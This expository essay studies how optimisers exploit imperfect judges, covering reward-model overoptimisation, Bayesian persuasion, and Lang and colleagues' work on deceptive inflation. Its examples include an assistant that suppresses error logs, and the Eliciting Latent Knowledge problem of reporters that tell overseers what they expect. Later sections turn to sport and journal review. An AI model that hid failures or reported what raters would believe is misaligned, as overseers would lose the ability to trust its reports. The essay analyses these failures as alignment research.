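*Overoptimisation* occurs when a policy's score on a reward model keeps rising while its true reward falls. Leo Gao and colleagues measured this in 2023, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. According to the summary of their results in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward at first rose with the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, then fell as the policy diverged further.

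Aouad and colleagues asked how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons that developers collect. They modelled the problem as choosing among responses whose true rewards are independent normal draws, using a dataset of pairwise preferences. Whatever the policy, its average gain over the starting policy is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, K the permitted divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. K limits the gain because a policy that must stay close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best responses. M limits it because a policy can't pick out good responses that the data say nothing about.

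For example, with 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the data can support a gain of at most about 3.58σ. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit only to 3.77σ. Allowing more divergence than the data can support has no guaranteed benefit and increases the risk of exploiting the reward model's mistakes. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, Aouad and colleagues found that a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

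But all this work defines "true" reward by the gold model's preferences. In Aouad and colleagues' noisy setting, the labels vary randomly around those preferences. More comparisons average out that randomness but can't remove an error that all the raters share. Gao's curve therefore shows what happens when a policy exploits a poor copy of the judge, but not how far it could exploit the judge herself.

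### Dividing effort between quality and appearance

In the contest, the essays already existed and the optimiser only chose among them. A student can also decide how to spend her time. Let her score be

q + k × m

where q is her work on quality, m is her work on appearance, and k is how many points a unit of appearance earns. A unit of quality earns one point. The student knows k and maximises her score minus the cost of her effort.

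Suppose first that neither kind of work makes the other harder, and that the total effort is (q² + m²)/2. An extra unit of quality adds 1 to her score and takes q in effort, so she stops at q = 1. By the same reasoning, she chooses m = k. If k is 2, her score is 5, of which appearance contributes 4. The judge has badly overestimated the essay, but its quality is the same as it would be if appearance didn't affect the score.

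Suppose both kinds of work take time from the same evenings, so that the cost is (q + m)²/2. An hour of either adds the same amount to the cost, so she spends all her time on whichever raises her score more. If k is below 1, she chooses q = 1 and m = 0. If k is above 1, she chooses q = 0 and m = k. When k rises from 0.9 to 1.1, her score rises from 1 to 1.21, and a judge who saw only the scores would think the essays had improved, even though her work on quality has dropped from 1 to 0.

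Most real tasks probably fall between these extremes. The cost function (q² + m² + qm)/2 makes each kind of work somewhat harder when she does more of the other. The table shows how much work she puts into quality under each cost function.

| Points per unit of appearance (k) | Separate costs | Partly shared cost | Fully shared cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
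| 1.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Appearance displaces quality when both draw on the same resources and appearance raises the judge's approval enough. Greater ability can raise the point at which this happens. If the student could produce two units of quality with the effort that one used to take, and quality and appearance drew on a fully shared pool of effort, she would switch to appearance only when k exceeded 2. But if practice also doubled the appearance she could produce with the same effort, the switching point would stay at 1.

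Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom developed the standard economic treatment of this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered an employer who can measure a worker's results on some tasks better than on others. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, stronger rewards for the better-measured tasks draw effort away from the rest. One of their examples was paying teachers based on pupils' test scores, which could lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. They showed that a fixed wage can work better if people will do some work without a bonus.

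The essay model can be adapted to show this. Suppose the student enjoys the first unit of work, so that her cost is (q + m − 1)²/2, and suppose k is above 1. With no reward for the score, she will happily do one unit of work and doesn't mind whether it goes into quality or appearance, so her teacher can ask her to spend it on quality. Even a tiny reward for the score makes her prefer appearance, and quality falls to zero. Holmström and Milgrom's model is richer, with noisy measurements and workers who dislike risk, but the reason for weakening the reward is similar. Weakening it helps only if the student would do good work anyway, because an optimiser with no such inclination would do nothing without a reward.

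Both of these models leave the judge passive, but in *Strategic Classification* (2016), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues had her anticipate manipulation. In their game, a "Jury" announces a rule for accepting people, and a "Contestant" can then spend resources to change the features that the rule uses. Those changes don't affect whether the contestant deserves acceptance.

Suppose candidates deserve to pass if their unmanipulated score is at least 1. Passing adds 1 to a candidate's utility and raising a score by d subtracts 2d, so nobody will raise it by more than 0.5. A pass mark of 1 would admit everyone who started at 0.5 or above. If the jury raises the mark to 1.5, only deserving candidates will pass, but those who started between 1 and 1.5 will have to manipulate their scores to get the verdict they deserved.

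This correction works because the jury knows how much effort manipulation takes and that effort is the same for everyone. A candidate who can raise his score with half the usual effort could start at 0.5 and still reach 1.5. A pass mark that suits ordinary candidates may therefore fail against a new optimiser that can manipulate its score more easily. The models don't cover whether real judges know how much effort manipulation takes, or how quickly they notice a change.

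### A prosecutor who chooses the inquiry

A judge who never makes mistakes in reasoning can still lose to an optimiser, as Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. Both he and the judge know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

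Without evidence, she acquits everybody. A perfect inquiry would convict exactly the guilty 30%. But the prosecutor can do better by choosing an inquiry that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three out of every seven innocent people. Among 100 defendants, it would work like this:

1. All 30 guilty defendants get an incriminating result.
2. Of the 70 innocent defendants, 30 also get an incriminating result. The other 40 get a result that clears them.
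3. The judge knows how the inquiry works, so she calculates that a defendant with an incriminating result has a 30/60 chance of being guilty. That is just enough for her to convict.

The judge convicts 60% of defendants, and half of those she convicts are innocent. The prosecutor hasn't lied or hidden a result, and the judge has interpreted every result correctly. No inquiry could get him more convictions. If she convicts only when guilt is at least 50% likely, then on average at least half of those she convicts must be guilty, and only 30% of defendants are guilty.

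The prosecutor's inquiry gives the judge just enough information to change her verdicts, but it doesn't make them more accurate. Of every 100 defendants, she now convicts 30 who are innocent. Without the inquiry she would have acquitted everyone, including 30 who are guilty, so she is wrong 30% of the time either way.

A stricter standard of proof would protect the judge. If she required 90% certainty of guilt, the prosecutor would have to design a better inquiry. He could then get at most 33% of defendants convicted, and only a tenth of those would be innocent. But she would need to commit to the standard in advance. She regards both kinds of error as equally bad, and once a result makes guilt 60% likely, acquitting is more likely to be an error than convicting.

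The same calculation applies to a coding assistant that chooses which tests to run before a reviewer accepts or rejects its program. Suppose 30% of its programs are correct, and all of these pass the tests, along with three-sevenths of the faulty ones. A reviewer who accepts any program that is at least 50% likely to be correct will accept 60% of them. Half of the programs she accepts are faulty, even though she reasons correctly about the test results.

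The prosecutor gains because the judge must turn a probability into a yes or no. If he were rewarded in proportion to her stated probability of guilt, no investigation would help him, because that probability would average 30% whichever one he chose. Asking the judge for a probability removes the advantage he gets from barely crossing a threshold, provided that she reports honestly and knows how he chose the evidence.

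Kamenica and Gentzkow assumed that the judge knows how the prosecutor's inquiry was designed, and that the prosecutor commits to the inquiry and reports whatever it finds. Chatbot raters, however, usually see an answer without knowing how many alternatives the developer discarded or which facts the model left out. A judge who doesn't allow for selective presentation can do worse than the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. They proved that sound reasoning is not enough to protect a judge, but they didn't estimate how much real judges lose or show that training would find the best inquiry for the prosecutor.

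### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who don't know how an agent behaves and see only part of what it does. In one example, a rater reads the log of a software assistant's work. The assistant acts in the full environment, but the rater has to guess from the log what happened, and she judges the work by its expected value under that guess.

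For each course of events, the model has a true value and an apparent value, which is the value the rater expects after seeing the log. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short, or zero. Averaged over everything a policy does, these quantities satisfy

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

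Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns to reward apparent value. Lang and colleagues defined two ways in which this can go wrong, each by comparison with a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* occurs when a policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value than the reference policy.
- *Overjustification* occurs when a policy has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower true value. The agent has given the rater a more accurate picture of its good work, at too high a price.

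To illustrate overjustification, Lang and colleagues describe a PhD student who meets her adviser for an hour a week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report on her work, but she spends the whole hour proving how much she has done, so they never discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem compares a policy that is optimal by true value with one that is optimal by apparent value. If neither is optimal by both measures, the second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In the proof, moving from the first policy to the second raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the left side of the equation goes up. The right side can go up only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

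Neither definition mentions intentions, so blind selection is enough to produce either failure.

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also add a short instruction that suppresses error messages. In the version they tested, doing so subtracts a further point if the installation fails. A failure with hidden errors leaves the same log as stopping after the driver. The rater's suspicion is the probability she assigns to a hidden failure when she sees that log.

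The table gives the average values for an assistant that has installed the driver, worked out from their formulas.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Assistant's choice | True value | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Try, and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Try, and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 50% | Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Try, and log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
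| 10% | Try, and hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |
| 10% | Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

When the installation has an even chance of working, the assistant should try it and log any errors. But if the rater's suspicion is 50%, hiding errors appears more valuable than logging them, so training produces deceptive inflation. Honest logging looks best only when suspicion is above five-sixths (about 83%), for example at 90%.

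More suspicion doesn't solve the problem in general, though. When the installation has only a 10% chance of working, the assistant should stop. But stopping leaves a log without errors, which a highly suspicious rater reads as a sign that the assistant is hiding a failure. She prefers an attempt that will probably fail with visible errors, so training produces overjustification. Lang and colleagues also describe an installation that leaves no message when it succeeds. If the rater assumes that silence means success, the assistant learns to skip the work, and if she distrusts silence, it learns to print long logs that she doesn't want to read.

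The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that developers have unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the best policy for the ratings. It also assumes that the rater's choices follow the expected values in a regular, if noisy, way and that her beliefs don't change as the assistant changes. A real rater who caught one hidden error might start checking for others. If she knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal on average, and this problem would disappear. The theorem shows that when ratings based on incomplete evidence lead to the wrong policy, that policy distorts the rater's estimates, wastes effort on correcting them, or does both. It doesn't show how often rating errors are large enough to matter in practice.

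### Modelling what the rater believed

Developers could try to correct the ratings by working out what the rater thought she was judging. If she praised a log because she believed the installation had worked, training should reward working installations instead of similar logs. Lang and colleagues analysed how much this correction could achieve if developers knew the rater's beliefs exactly.

Even then, the ratings may not determine what she values. Suppose that after reading a log, she thinks events A and B are equally likely to have happened. If A is worth 1 to her and B is worth −5, the log is worth the average, −2. It would also be worth −2 if the two values were swapped. Unless some other log helps her tell A from B, no number of ratings will be enough to work out which she prefers. Lang and colleagues call the set of such undetectable differences the *ambiguity*, and showed that it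 can be large enough to allow disastrous policies. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so ratings can't be used to learn how much the rater would object to hiding them.

In other cases, the ratings contain enough information to recover the rater's values, and small mistakes about her beliefs cause only small mistakes about her values. Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four versions of their examples, with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected method found it in three. They attributed one of these three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the rater's values would still be ambiguous in that version.

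With a real rater, developers would have to find out what she believes, but nobody has a probability in mind for every possible sequence of events on a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore suggest describing her beliefs through fewer features, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball or only appeared to. They propose using a capable AI model's internal representations in place of those features, so that nobody has to list them.

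A second model would then have to represent what the rater believes about the features. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version that might share the rater's blind spots. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they didn't test it. Their method also requires the rater to recognise every important kind of fault at least some of the time. If she never sees or suspects a certain security flaw, her ratings can't be used to infer how much she would mind it.

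### Human simulators and direct translators

Another approach is to ask the AI system what happened. If it knows that the installation failed, an honest answer would give the rater what she needs. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, examines the difficulty of training a system to give such answers.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses a vault that protects a diamond as its main example. An AI system controls the vault and predicts what its cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so that the footage looks normal. The system could predict that footage by working out what the thief will do. Its internal calculations would then include the fact that the diamond is gone, but the owner, who sees only the footage, could not tell.

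Developers want to train a *reporter*, an additional part of the system that reads its internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They collect cases in which people have answered the question, and train the reporter to give the same answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described two kinds of reporter that might result:

- A *direct translator* finds what the system has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words that people understand.
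- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer.

When the footage is reliable, both reporters give the same answers. If the thief fools the camera with a picture, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. Like Holmes's bad man, the human simulator predicts the judge's answer to every question and gives that as its own.

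Human labels alone can't make training favour the direct translator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 990 right. The direct translator disagrees with ten of the labels and a perfect human simulator disagrees with none, so training would favour the simulator. If the developers find and remove the ten mistakes, both reporters match all the remaining labels, and the data favour neither. Adding more cases that people label correctly leaves the two tied, and any case they label wrongly puts the simulator ahead again.

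Better evidence sometimes helps. If the owner opens the vault and finds it empty, she can label the answer "it is still there" as wrong. But a simulator can also learn to predict what she would conclude after opening the vault. It would then answer correctly whenever her inspection revealed the truth, and incorrectly only when she was still fooled after inspecting. Human raters can't supply a correct label for a deceptive case that would pass every check they know how to make.

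Developers would need something other than the labels to favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The direct translator might be simpler or need less computation, in which case developers could reward simplicity or speed. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several such strategies and described possible situations in which each would still produce a human simulator. The simulator could be simpler, for example, if the system's representation of the world is very hard to translate into human terms. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected a strategy if they found one plausible counterexample.

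That standard makes their argument weaker as a forecast. They didn't show that ordinary training usually produces human simulators, and a perfect simulation of a person might be much harder to learn than a translation. A real reporter might also mix the two, translating in familiar cases and predicting what people would say in strange ones. Agreement with human answers would not show which it was doing. In 2024, Lang and colleagues still described the general problem as unsolved.

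## Field measurements from sport and journal review

A modeller can define how good a piece of work is, but in real life somebody has to measure it, and often the judge's verdict is the only measurement. Sport is informative because cameras record what happened independently of what the official decided. In 2006 the broadcast company Sportvision began offering PITCHf/x, a system that takes 27 images of each baseball pitch in flight and fits a curve to them, so analysts can work out where the ball crossed the plate, whatever the umpire called. Football has no such instrument for fouls, but an observer with slow-motion replays from several angles can judge a fall better than a referee who saw it once. For journal articles, researchers have had to rely on patterns across thousands of reported results, which can show that something is wrong but not which results are at fault.

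### How analysts measure framing

MLB's *ABS Metrics Documentation*, a guide to the league's 2026 statistics, gives an example of a framing score. Enmanuel De Jesus threw Fernando Tatis Jr. a pitch that clipped the edge of the strike zone. Based on the pitch's location and both players' handedness, an umpire had a 46% chance of calling it a strike. The umpire called it a ball, so the catcher's score fell by 0.46. A strike call would have raised it by 0.54. A catcher with no influence on umpires will average about zero over many pitches.

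As in Josh Herzenberg's training game, the benchmark is umpires' usual calls, not the rulebook. De Jesus's pitch was a true strike, and a catcher who got that call would have gained 0.54 for helping the umpire get it right. A high framing score therefore shows that a catcher influences umpires, but some of the extra strikes will have been correct calls.

Crediting the catcher with everything that location doesn't explain would also be too generous, because the pitcher, the batter, the umpire and the count all affect the call. Deshpande and Wyner tried to separate these influences for the 2014 season:

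1. They used calls from 2011 to 2013 to estimate the chance of a strike at each location, with separate estimates for left- and right-handed batters and pitchers.
2. They took the 308,388 pitches from 2014 that passed within a foot of the strike zone without the batter swinging, and fitted a model of the umpires' calls.
3. For each pitch, they compared the chance of a strike with the actual catcher and with a baseline catcher, Brayan Pena, keeping everything else the same.
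4. They multiplied the difference by the number of runs that a strike saves in that count, and added up the results for each catcher.

If P is the probability of a strike, the model has the form

log(P / (1 − P)) = location + count + catcher + pitcher + batter

where each word on the right stands for a number that the model estimates. The location term also varies from umpire to umpire. Suppose a catcher's number is 0.4 higher than Pena's. On a pitch that umpires call a strike half the time with Pena catching, he raises the chance to about 60%. On a pitch down the middle, he raises it from 99% to 99.3%. The same skill is worth far more on a close pitch.

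A called strike is also worth more in some counts than in others. With no balls and one strike, it saves the fielding team about 0.06 runs on average compared with a called ball. With a full count, as in Miami when Cory Blaser called Geraldo Perdomo out, it saves 0.54 runs.

Deshpande and Wyner estimated that Miguel Montero's framing saved his team 25.7 runs in 2014 compared with Pena's, with a 95% interval from 15.6 to 35.1. This was the highest total that year, and Jarrod Saltalamacchia's was the lowest, at −24.0. By a common rule of thumb, ten runs are worth about one win, so Montero's framing was worth two or three wins over a season. The individual calls behind his total are hard to notice. At the average value of a called strike, 0.11 runs, he gained about 230 extra strikes, or one for every 35 called pitches he caught.

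Location still explains most of what umpires do. When Deshpande and Wyner predicted calls from 2015, a model with only location and umpires was wrong on 25.6% of pitches along the edge of the zone. Adding the count and the players reduced this to 24.4%. For the two pitches that fans had compared, the model gave Dallas Keuchel's an 82% chance of being called a strike and Masahiro Tanaka's 63%. Keuchel's catcher contributed about four percentage points and Tanaka's about one, so framing explains only a small part of the gap.

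### Whether framing is a lasting skill

Deshpande and Wyner tested whether catchers' framing scores were mostly luck by checking how well a catcher's score in one season predicted his score in the next. They used 56 catchers who played in every season from 2012 to 2015, and adjusted for the different pitches each man received. The correlation between seasons was 0.70 from 2012 to 2013, 0.71 from 2013 to 2014 and 0.58 from 2014 to 2015. They compared this with the stability of slugging percentage, a standard measure of a batter's power. Framing is a real and fairly lasting trait, though one season is not enough to rank the good framers against each other.

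The lower correlation at the end might be chance, but the press had paid much more attention to framing after the 2014 season. Deshpande and Wyner suggested that umpires may have become stricter with catchers known for it, which would mean that the umpires had started to model the catchers.

Clubs took some time to act on framing. Analysts had been studying it since 2008, but Deshpande and Wyner wrote in 2017 that it had been "overlooked and undervalued until just recently". They cited press reports of clubs that considered framing when choosing players, including one about the Houston Astros' trade in November 2014 for the catcher Hank Conger, who came first in their adjusted ranking for that season. But the skill was difficult to price. Their interval for the value of framing by Jonathan Lucroy, another strong framer, ran from $5.7 million to $21.3 million in 2014.

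The spread between catchers may have narrowed since. Sports Info Solutions' *Bad Pitch Framers Lead in ABS Challenge Success* (2026) lists Shea Langeliers' −36 runs as the lowest total for any catcher since the start of 2022. Saltalamacchia lost two-thirds as many runs in one season. The two measures differ, so this is only a hint that clubs stopped employing bad framers or taught them to improve.

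Season totals don't show whether catchers model umpires. A catcher could have naturally smooth hands and never think about the umpire, and a club that signed him for his results would be exploiting umpires through selection. Deshpande and Wyner tried a model in which each catcher could affect each umpire differently, as might happen if catchers tailored their technique to the umpire. It predicted the 2015 calls slightly worse than the simpler model, and they concluded that one season has too little data to estimate such effects. The evidence that catchers model umpires comes from coaching, in Herzenberg's game and the data that clubs keep on umpires' tendencies.

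### Race, cameras and the strike zone

Catchers influence umpires by how they receive the ball. In *Strike Three*, Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2011) studied the influence of the umpire and pitcher having the same race or ethnicity, which no player controls. If umpires consistently favour some pitchers, pitchers can learn the pattern and exploit it.

According to SMU, the Dallas university where Sulaeman taught, the data covered 3.5 million pitches from 2004 to 2008. Umpires had to call 1.89 million of these a ball or a strike. About 89% of umpires and 70% of pitchers were white.

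The league had installed QuesTec, a camera system that tracked each pitch to the plate, in only about a third of its ballparks. According to SABR's *Umpire Analytics*, umpires received a disc with the plotted pitches from their games. The league considered an umpire's work substandard if more than 10% of his calls differed from QuesTec's. Umpires therefore knew that the league would check their calls in some parks and not in others.

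Parsons and colleagues compared calls in the two kinds of park, controlling for the individual pitcher, umpire and batter, and for the inning, count and score. The table shows by how many percentage points the chance of a called strike changed when the umpire and pitcher matched.

| Pitcher | Parks without QuesTec | Parks with QuesTec |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | +0.63 | −1.03 |
| White | +0.25 | −0.33 |

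Umpires favoured pitchers of their own group when there were no cameras, at poorly attended games, and on pitches that could not end the batter's turn. The favouritism disappeared when more people were watching or more depended on the call. Parsons and colleagues interpreted this as a preference that umpires expressed when doing so was unlikely to have consequences for them.

The effects are small. An earlier version of the study put the average advantage without QuesTec at 0.63 points across all pitchers, which SABR's *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?* translated into one extra strike for every 159 called pitches. With QuesTec, matched pitchers had a disadvantage of 0.35 points. *The Hamermesh umpire/race study revisited* (2008) pointed out that this second figure was only about one standard error from zero, so it could easily be chance. The two figures differed by two standard errors,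 just enough to count as significant by the usual convention.

Later researchers disagreed about the bias. Tainsky, Mills and Winfree (2015), in *Further Examination of Potential Discrimination Among MLB Umpires*, tested several statistical models that accounted for pitch location and monitoring. They found mixed results and concluded that evidence of own-race bias is "sensitive to specification and methodology". The evidence also depended on the data set, the period and how researchers classified players by race.

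*Would “Robot Umpires” Reduce Discrimination?*, a thesis by Snowdon, again found, in more than 3 million pitches, that umpires' mistakes tended to favour players of their own race. The effect was about 0.3 percentage points, according to Baseball Prospectus' *Moonshot*, and didn't shrink between 2008 and 2020. By then the league was tracking pitches in every park, so if Snowdon is right, monitoring did not eliminate the bias. But the sample has no unmonitored parks, so it can't show what umpires would have done if nobody had been checking.

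### Did pitchers adjust to the umpire?

A biased umpire gives a pitcher a reason to change his pitches. If the pitcher expects the umpire to call close pitches strikes, he can aim for the edge of the zone, where the ball is hard to hit, and rely on the umpire if the batter doesn't swing. A pitcher who expects harsh calls has to throw closer to the middle, where his pitches are clearly strikes but easier to hit.

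Parsons and colleagues found that in parks without QuesTec, pitchers threw to the edges more often when they matched the umpire, whereas in QuesTec parks matching made almost no difference to location. Matched pitchers also had a slight preference for curveballs in QuesTec parks and one four times as strong in the others. Pitchers who expected bias against them threw more pitches that left the umpire little discretion, such as fastballs over the plate. This caution may have indirectly harmed them more than the calls themselves did. Parsons and colleagues estimated that the bias lowered minority starting pitchers' pay by between $50,000 and $400,000 a year.

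This is better evidence of modelling than the framing scores, because the pitchers' behaviour depended on who the umpire was and whether anybody was checking him. A catcher's framing could come from naturally smooth hands, which would be the same in every park. Still, the pitchers needn't have had any view about race. A pitcher who gets two generous calls on the outside edge in the first inning will probably throw there again in the second, and over many games this would produce much the same pattern. He would be learning about the umpire, but only from recent rewards. Managers don't seem to have planned around the bias either, since Parsons and colleagues found no sign that visiting teams changed their pitching line-ups to keep minority pitchers away from white umpires.

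The doubt about the umpires also partly applies to the finding about pitchers. If the favouritism in unmonitored parks was an artefact of the statistical model, it is unclear what the pitchers were responding to. However, their adjustment would make real favouritism harder to detect, because a pitcher who expects generous calls throws more doubtful pitches. This lowers his share of called strikes and hides part of the favour he receives.

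Only some of this adjustment is exploitation. A favoured pitcher who throws just outside the strike zone and gets a strike has profited from the umpire's error. A pitcher who throws down the middle because he distrusts the umpire has also modelled his judge, but he did so to make sure his pitch was clearly a strike under the rules.

### Dives in football

The purpose of a dive in football is clearer. The player falls as though an opponent had fouled him, hoping the referee will award a free kick or a penalty. For *Receivers Limit the Prevalence of Deception in Humans*, David, Condon and colleagues (2011) watched 60 televised matches, ten from each of six professional leagues, and sorted the falls.

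One observer classified all the falls, using replays, slow motion and several camera angles. A fall counted as a dive if the player intentionally imitated the effects of a tackle when an opponent had made little or no contact, and as a tackle if contact had brought him down. The observer excluded falls where the player had slipped or tripped.

To check consistency, the observer relabelled ten randomly chosen falls from every match, and almost all the labels stayed the same. This shows that the observer applied the definition consistently, but the labels could still be wrong, since someone who regularly mistook clumsy falls for dives would have scored just as well. David and colleagues cited earlier research in which people who weren't referees reliably told dives from other falls on television replays. A second observer who didn't know the referee's decisions would have been a stronger check.

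The observer classified 169 of 2,803 falls as dives, or 6%. That is about three dives per match, compared with 44 tackles. Referees awarded a free kick for about a third of the dives and 45% of the tackles. The 45% figure doesn't measure accuracy, because many tackles are legal. But a free kick for a dive is an error if the observer was right about the fall. Referees didn't punish any of the 169 dives.

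Players dived most where a free kick would help them most. David and colleagues adjusted for the size of each area and found that players dived twice as often in the penalty area they were attacking as in any part of their own half. Players also dived more when the score was level than when they were winning or losing, though this may be partly because teams spend more of a match level.

Dives near the opponents' goal succeeded less often, and David and colleagues inferred that players did not seem to take their chances of success into account. That doesn't follow, because a player should also consider the size of the reward. If a penalty is worth 0.8 goals and a midfield free kick 0.02, a dive for a penalty that fools one referee in ten is worth 0.08 goals on average, while a midfield dive that fools five in ten is worth 0.01. A player who modelled referees well would therefore still dive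 in the penalty area.

The referee's position seemed to matter. David and colleagues assumed that referees stay near the centre of the pitch, and used distance from the centre to estimate distance from the referee. Referees rewarded a significantly smaller share of dives than of tackles in the central zones, but not farther out. A better view of the play may have helped them tell dives from tackles. They may also have been reluctant to give free kicks near the goal, where the decision could settle the match.

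In leagues where players dived more, referees also rewarded a larger share of the dives. The two rankings matched exactly, though only six leagues were compared. David and colleagues had expected the opposite, because in nature a deceptive signal tends to work less well as it becomes more common. Perhaps players dive more where referees are easier to fool. Players in some leagues might also be better at diving, and so do it more and succeed more often.

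A player who dives needs at least a simple model of the judge, since he has to expect that the referee may mistake his fall for the result of a foul. But David and colleagues included this intention in their definition of a dive, so the observer had to infer it from the footage. Dives in their data vary with what the player stands to gain, but the data don't show whether players adjust to individual referees. The differences between leagues could come from selection, if clubs keep the players who win free kicks without asking how they do it.

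### Results that just pass the threshold

Journal reviewers are supposed to judge whether a study is sound and worth publishing, and there is no equivalent of a video replay to check their verdicts against. But many empirical papers report a number that has a conventional pass mark, so researchers can check whether suspiciously many results only just pass.

The number is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Economists commonly call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.10, 0.05 or 0.01. A p-value of 0.049 is hardly better evidence than one of 0.051. If authors reported everything they tested and journals ignored the thresholds, we would not expect results to bunch just below 0.05.

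Authors can cause bunching by trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, which is called *p-hacking*. Suppose an economist studies a policy that does nothing and tests five unrelated outcomes. She has a 23% chance of finding at least one with a p-value below 0.05, and she can report that one and leave out the others. Editors and reviewers can also cause bunching by accepting papers with significant results and rejecting the rest, which is called *publication bias*. Earlier work by Brodeur and others had found bunching in leading economics journals, but published papers alone can't show who was responsible.

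*Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) uses submissions to the *Journal of Human Resources* from 2013 to 2018 and the reviewers' recommendations. The journal accepts about 6% of submissions, and an editor rejects roughly a third without sending them to reviewers (desk rejection). Brodeur and colleagues collected 20,206 test statistics from the main results of rejected papers and of the first and final drafts of accepted ones.

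The first drafts already had too many results around the 10% and 5% thresholds. The journal's reviewers could not have caused this, since they had not yet seen the papers. Other journals might have, because authors often send a paper to a higher-ranked journal first and may revise it after a rejection.

Brodeur and colleagues took results close to a significance threshold and measured what share fell on the significant side. The table gives the differences between groups in percentage points, adjusted for the editor, the research method and the authors' backgrounds, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

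| Comparison | 10% threshold | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Desk-rejected papers, compared with papers sent to reviewers | +11.9 (4.8) | +2.2 (4.7) |
| Papers with strongly positive reviews, compared with recommended rejections | +4.6 (4.3) | +8.3 (5.0) |
| First drafts of accepted papers, compared with final drafts | +1.0 (3.8) | +2.7 (3.9) |
| Accepted papers, compared with all rejected papers | −1.3 (4.0) | 0.0 (3.9) |

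Editors were more likely to reject papers with results that only just passed the 10% threshold. This suggests that such results didn't easily fool them, though the papers may also have been worse in other ways that the editors noticed. Reviewers seem to have liked results just past the 5% threshold, although the evidence for this is itself significant only at the 10% level. The two tendencies roughly cancelled out, and accepted papers had about as many barely significant results as rejected ones. The journal's review process therefore neither created the problem nor removed it.

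Rounding weakens the case against authors, because papers usually report rounded numbers and this can produce a pile of results at a ratio of exactly 2 without any misconduct. For example, an estimate of 0.020 with a standard error of 0.010 gives a ratio of 2, just past the 5% threshold of 1.96, but the unrounded ratio could be anywhere from about 1.86 to 2.16. When Brodeur and colleagues corrected for rounding, most of their formal tests no longer detected p-hacking, though the overall shape of the distribution was similar and the difference in desk rejections remained.

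### What authors believed about reviewers

Test statistics can't show why an author dropped an analysis, so Brodeur and colleagues also surveyed economists who had published in leading journals. They invited 561 and received 143 complete replies. Within the previous five years, 30% had stopped a study after finding no significant effect, and 27% had held back a paper for that reason. Nearly half had reported only some of the outcomes they examined, and 24% had changed a hypothesis to fit the results. Some of these decisions can be innocent, since journal articles have limited space and an author may drop an outcome because the data were poor.

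The survey also asked authors to rate how much statistical significance influences editors and reviewers, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average answer was 8. For each extra point, an author was 8 percentage points more likely to have stopped a study or held back a paper after a null result. This link between what authors believed about the judge and what they did is the most direct sign of modelling in any of these cases. However, it is a correlation from a small survey with a low response rate, and people who gave up on null results may have blamed reviewers afterwards.

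Brodeur and colleagues concluded that many economists "(falsely)" believe editors and reviewers strongly prefer significant results. Their data don't fully support "falsely", because they could only study papers that authors had submitted. The survey suggests that authors hold back many null results, and nobody knows how those papers would have fared. It also gave weak evidence that the most successful authors were the most likely to hold them back.

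Modelling the judge can distort what gets published even when the model is mistaken. An author who wrongly expects reviewers to reject a null result won't submit it, so no reviewer gets the chance to prove her wrong. Journals then fill with significant results, which other authors may take as evidence that reviewers demand them.

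## What happened when sports changed how calls are made

Sports leagues can sometimes change how officials make calls, whereas an economist who expects reviewers to reject null results can't replace them with more careful ones to see whether authors behave differently. When a league gives players a right of appeal, lets officials watch replays, or tells referees to stop rewarding a particular trick, players have less to gain from the officials' errors. Researchers call such a change a *natural experiment* because nobody made it for the sake of research, but they can still compare what players did before and after it. The comparison is misleading if something else changed at the same time, which is usually the case in sport.

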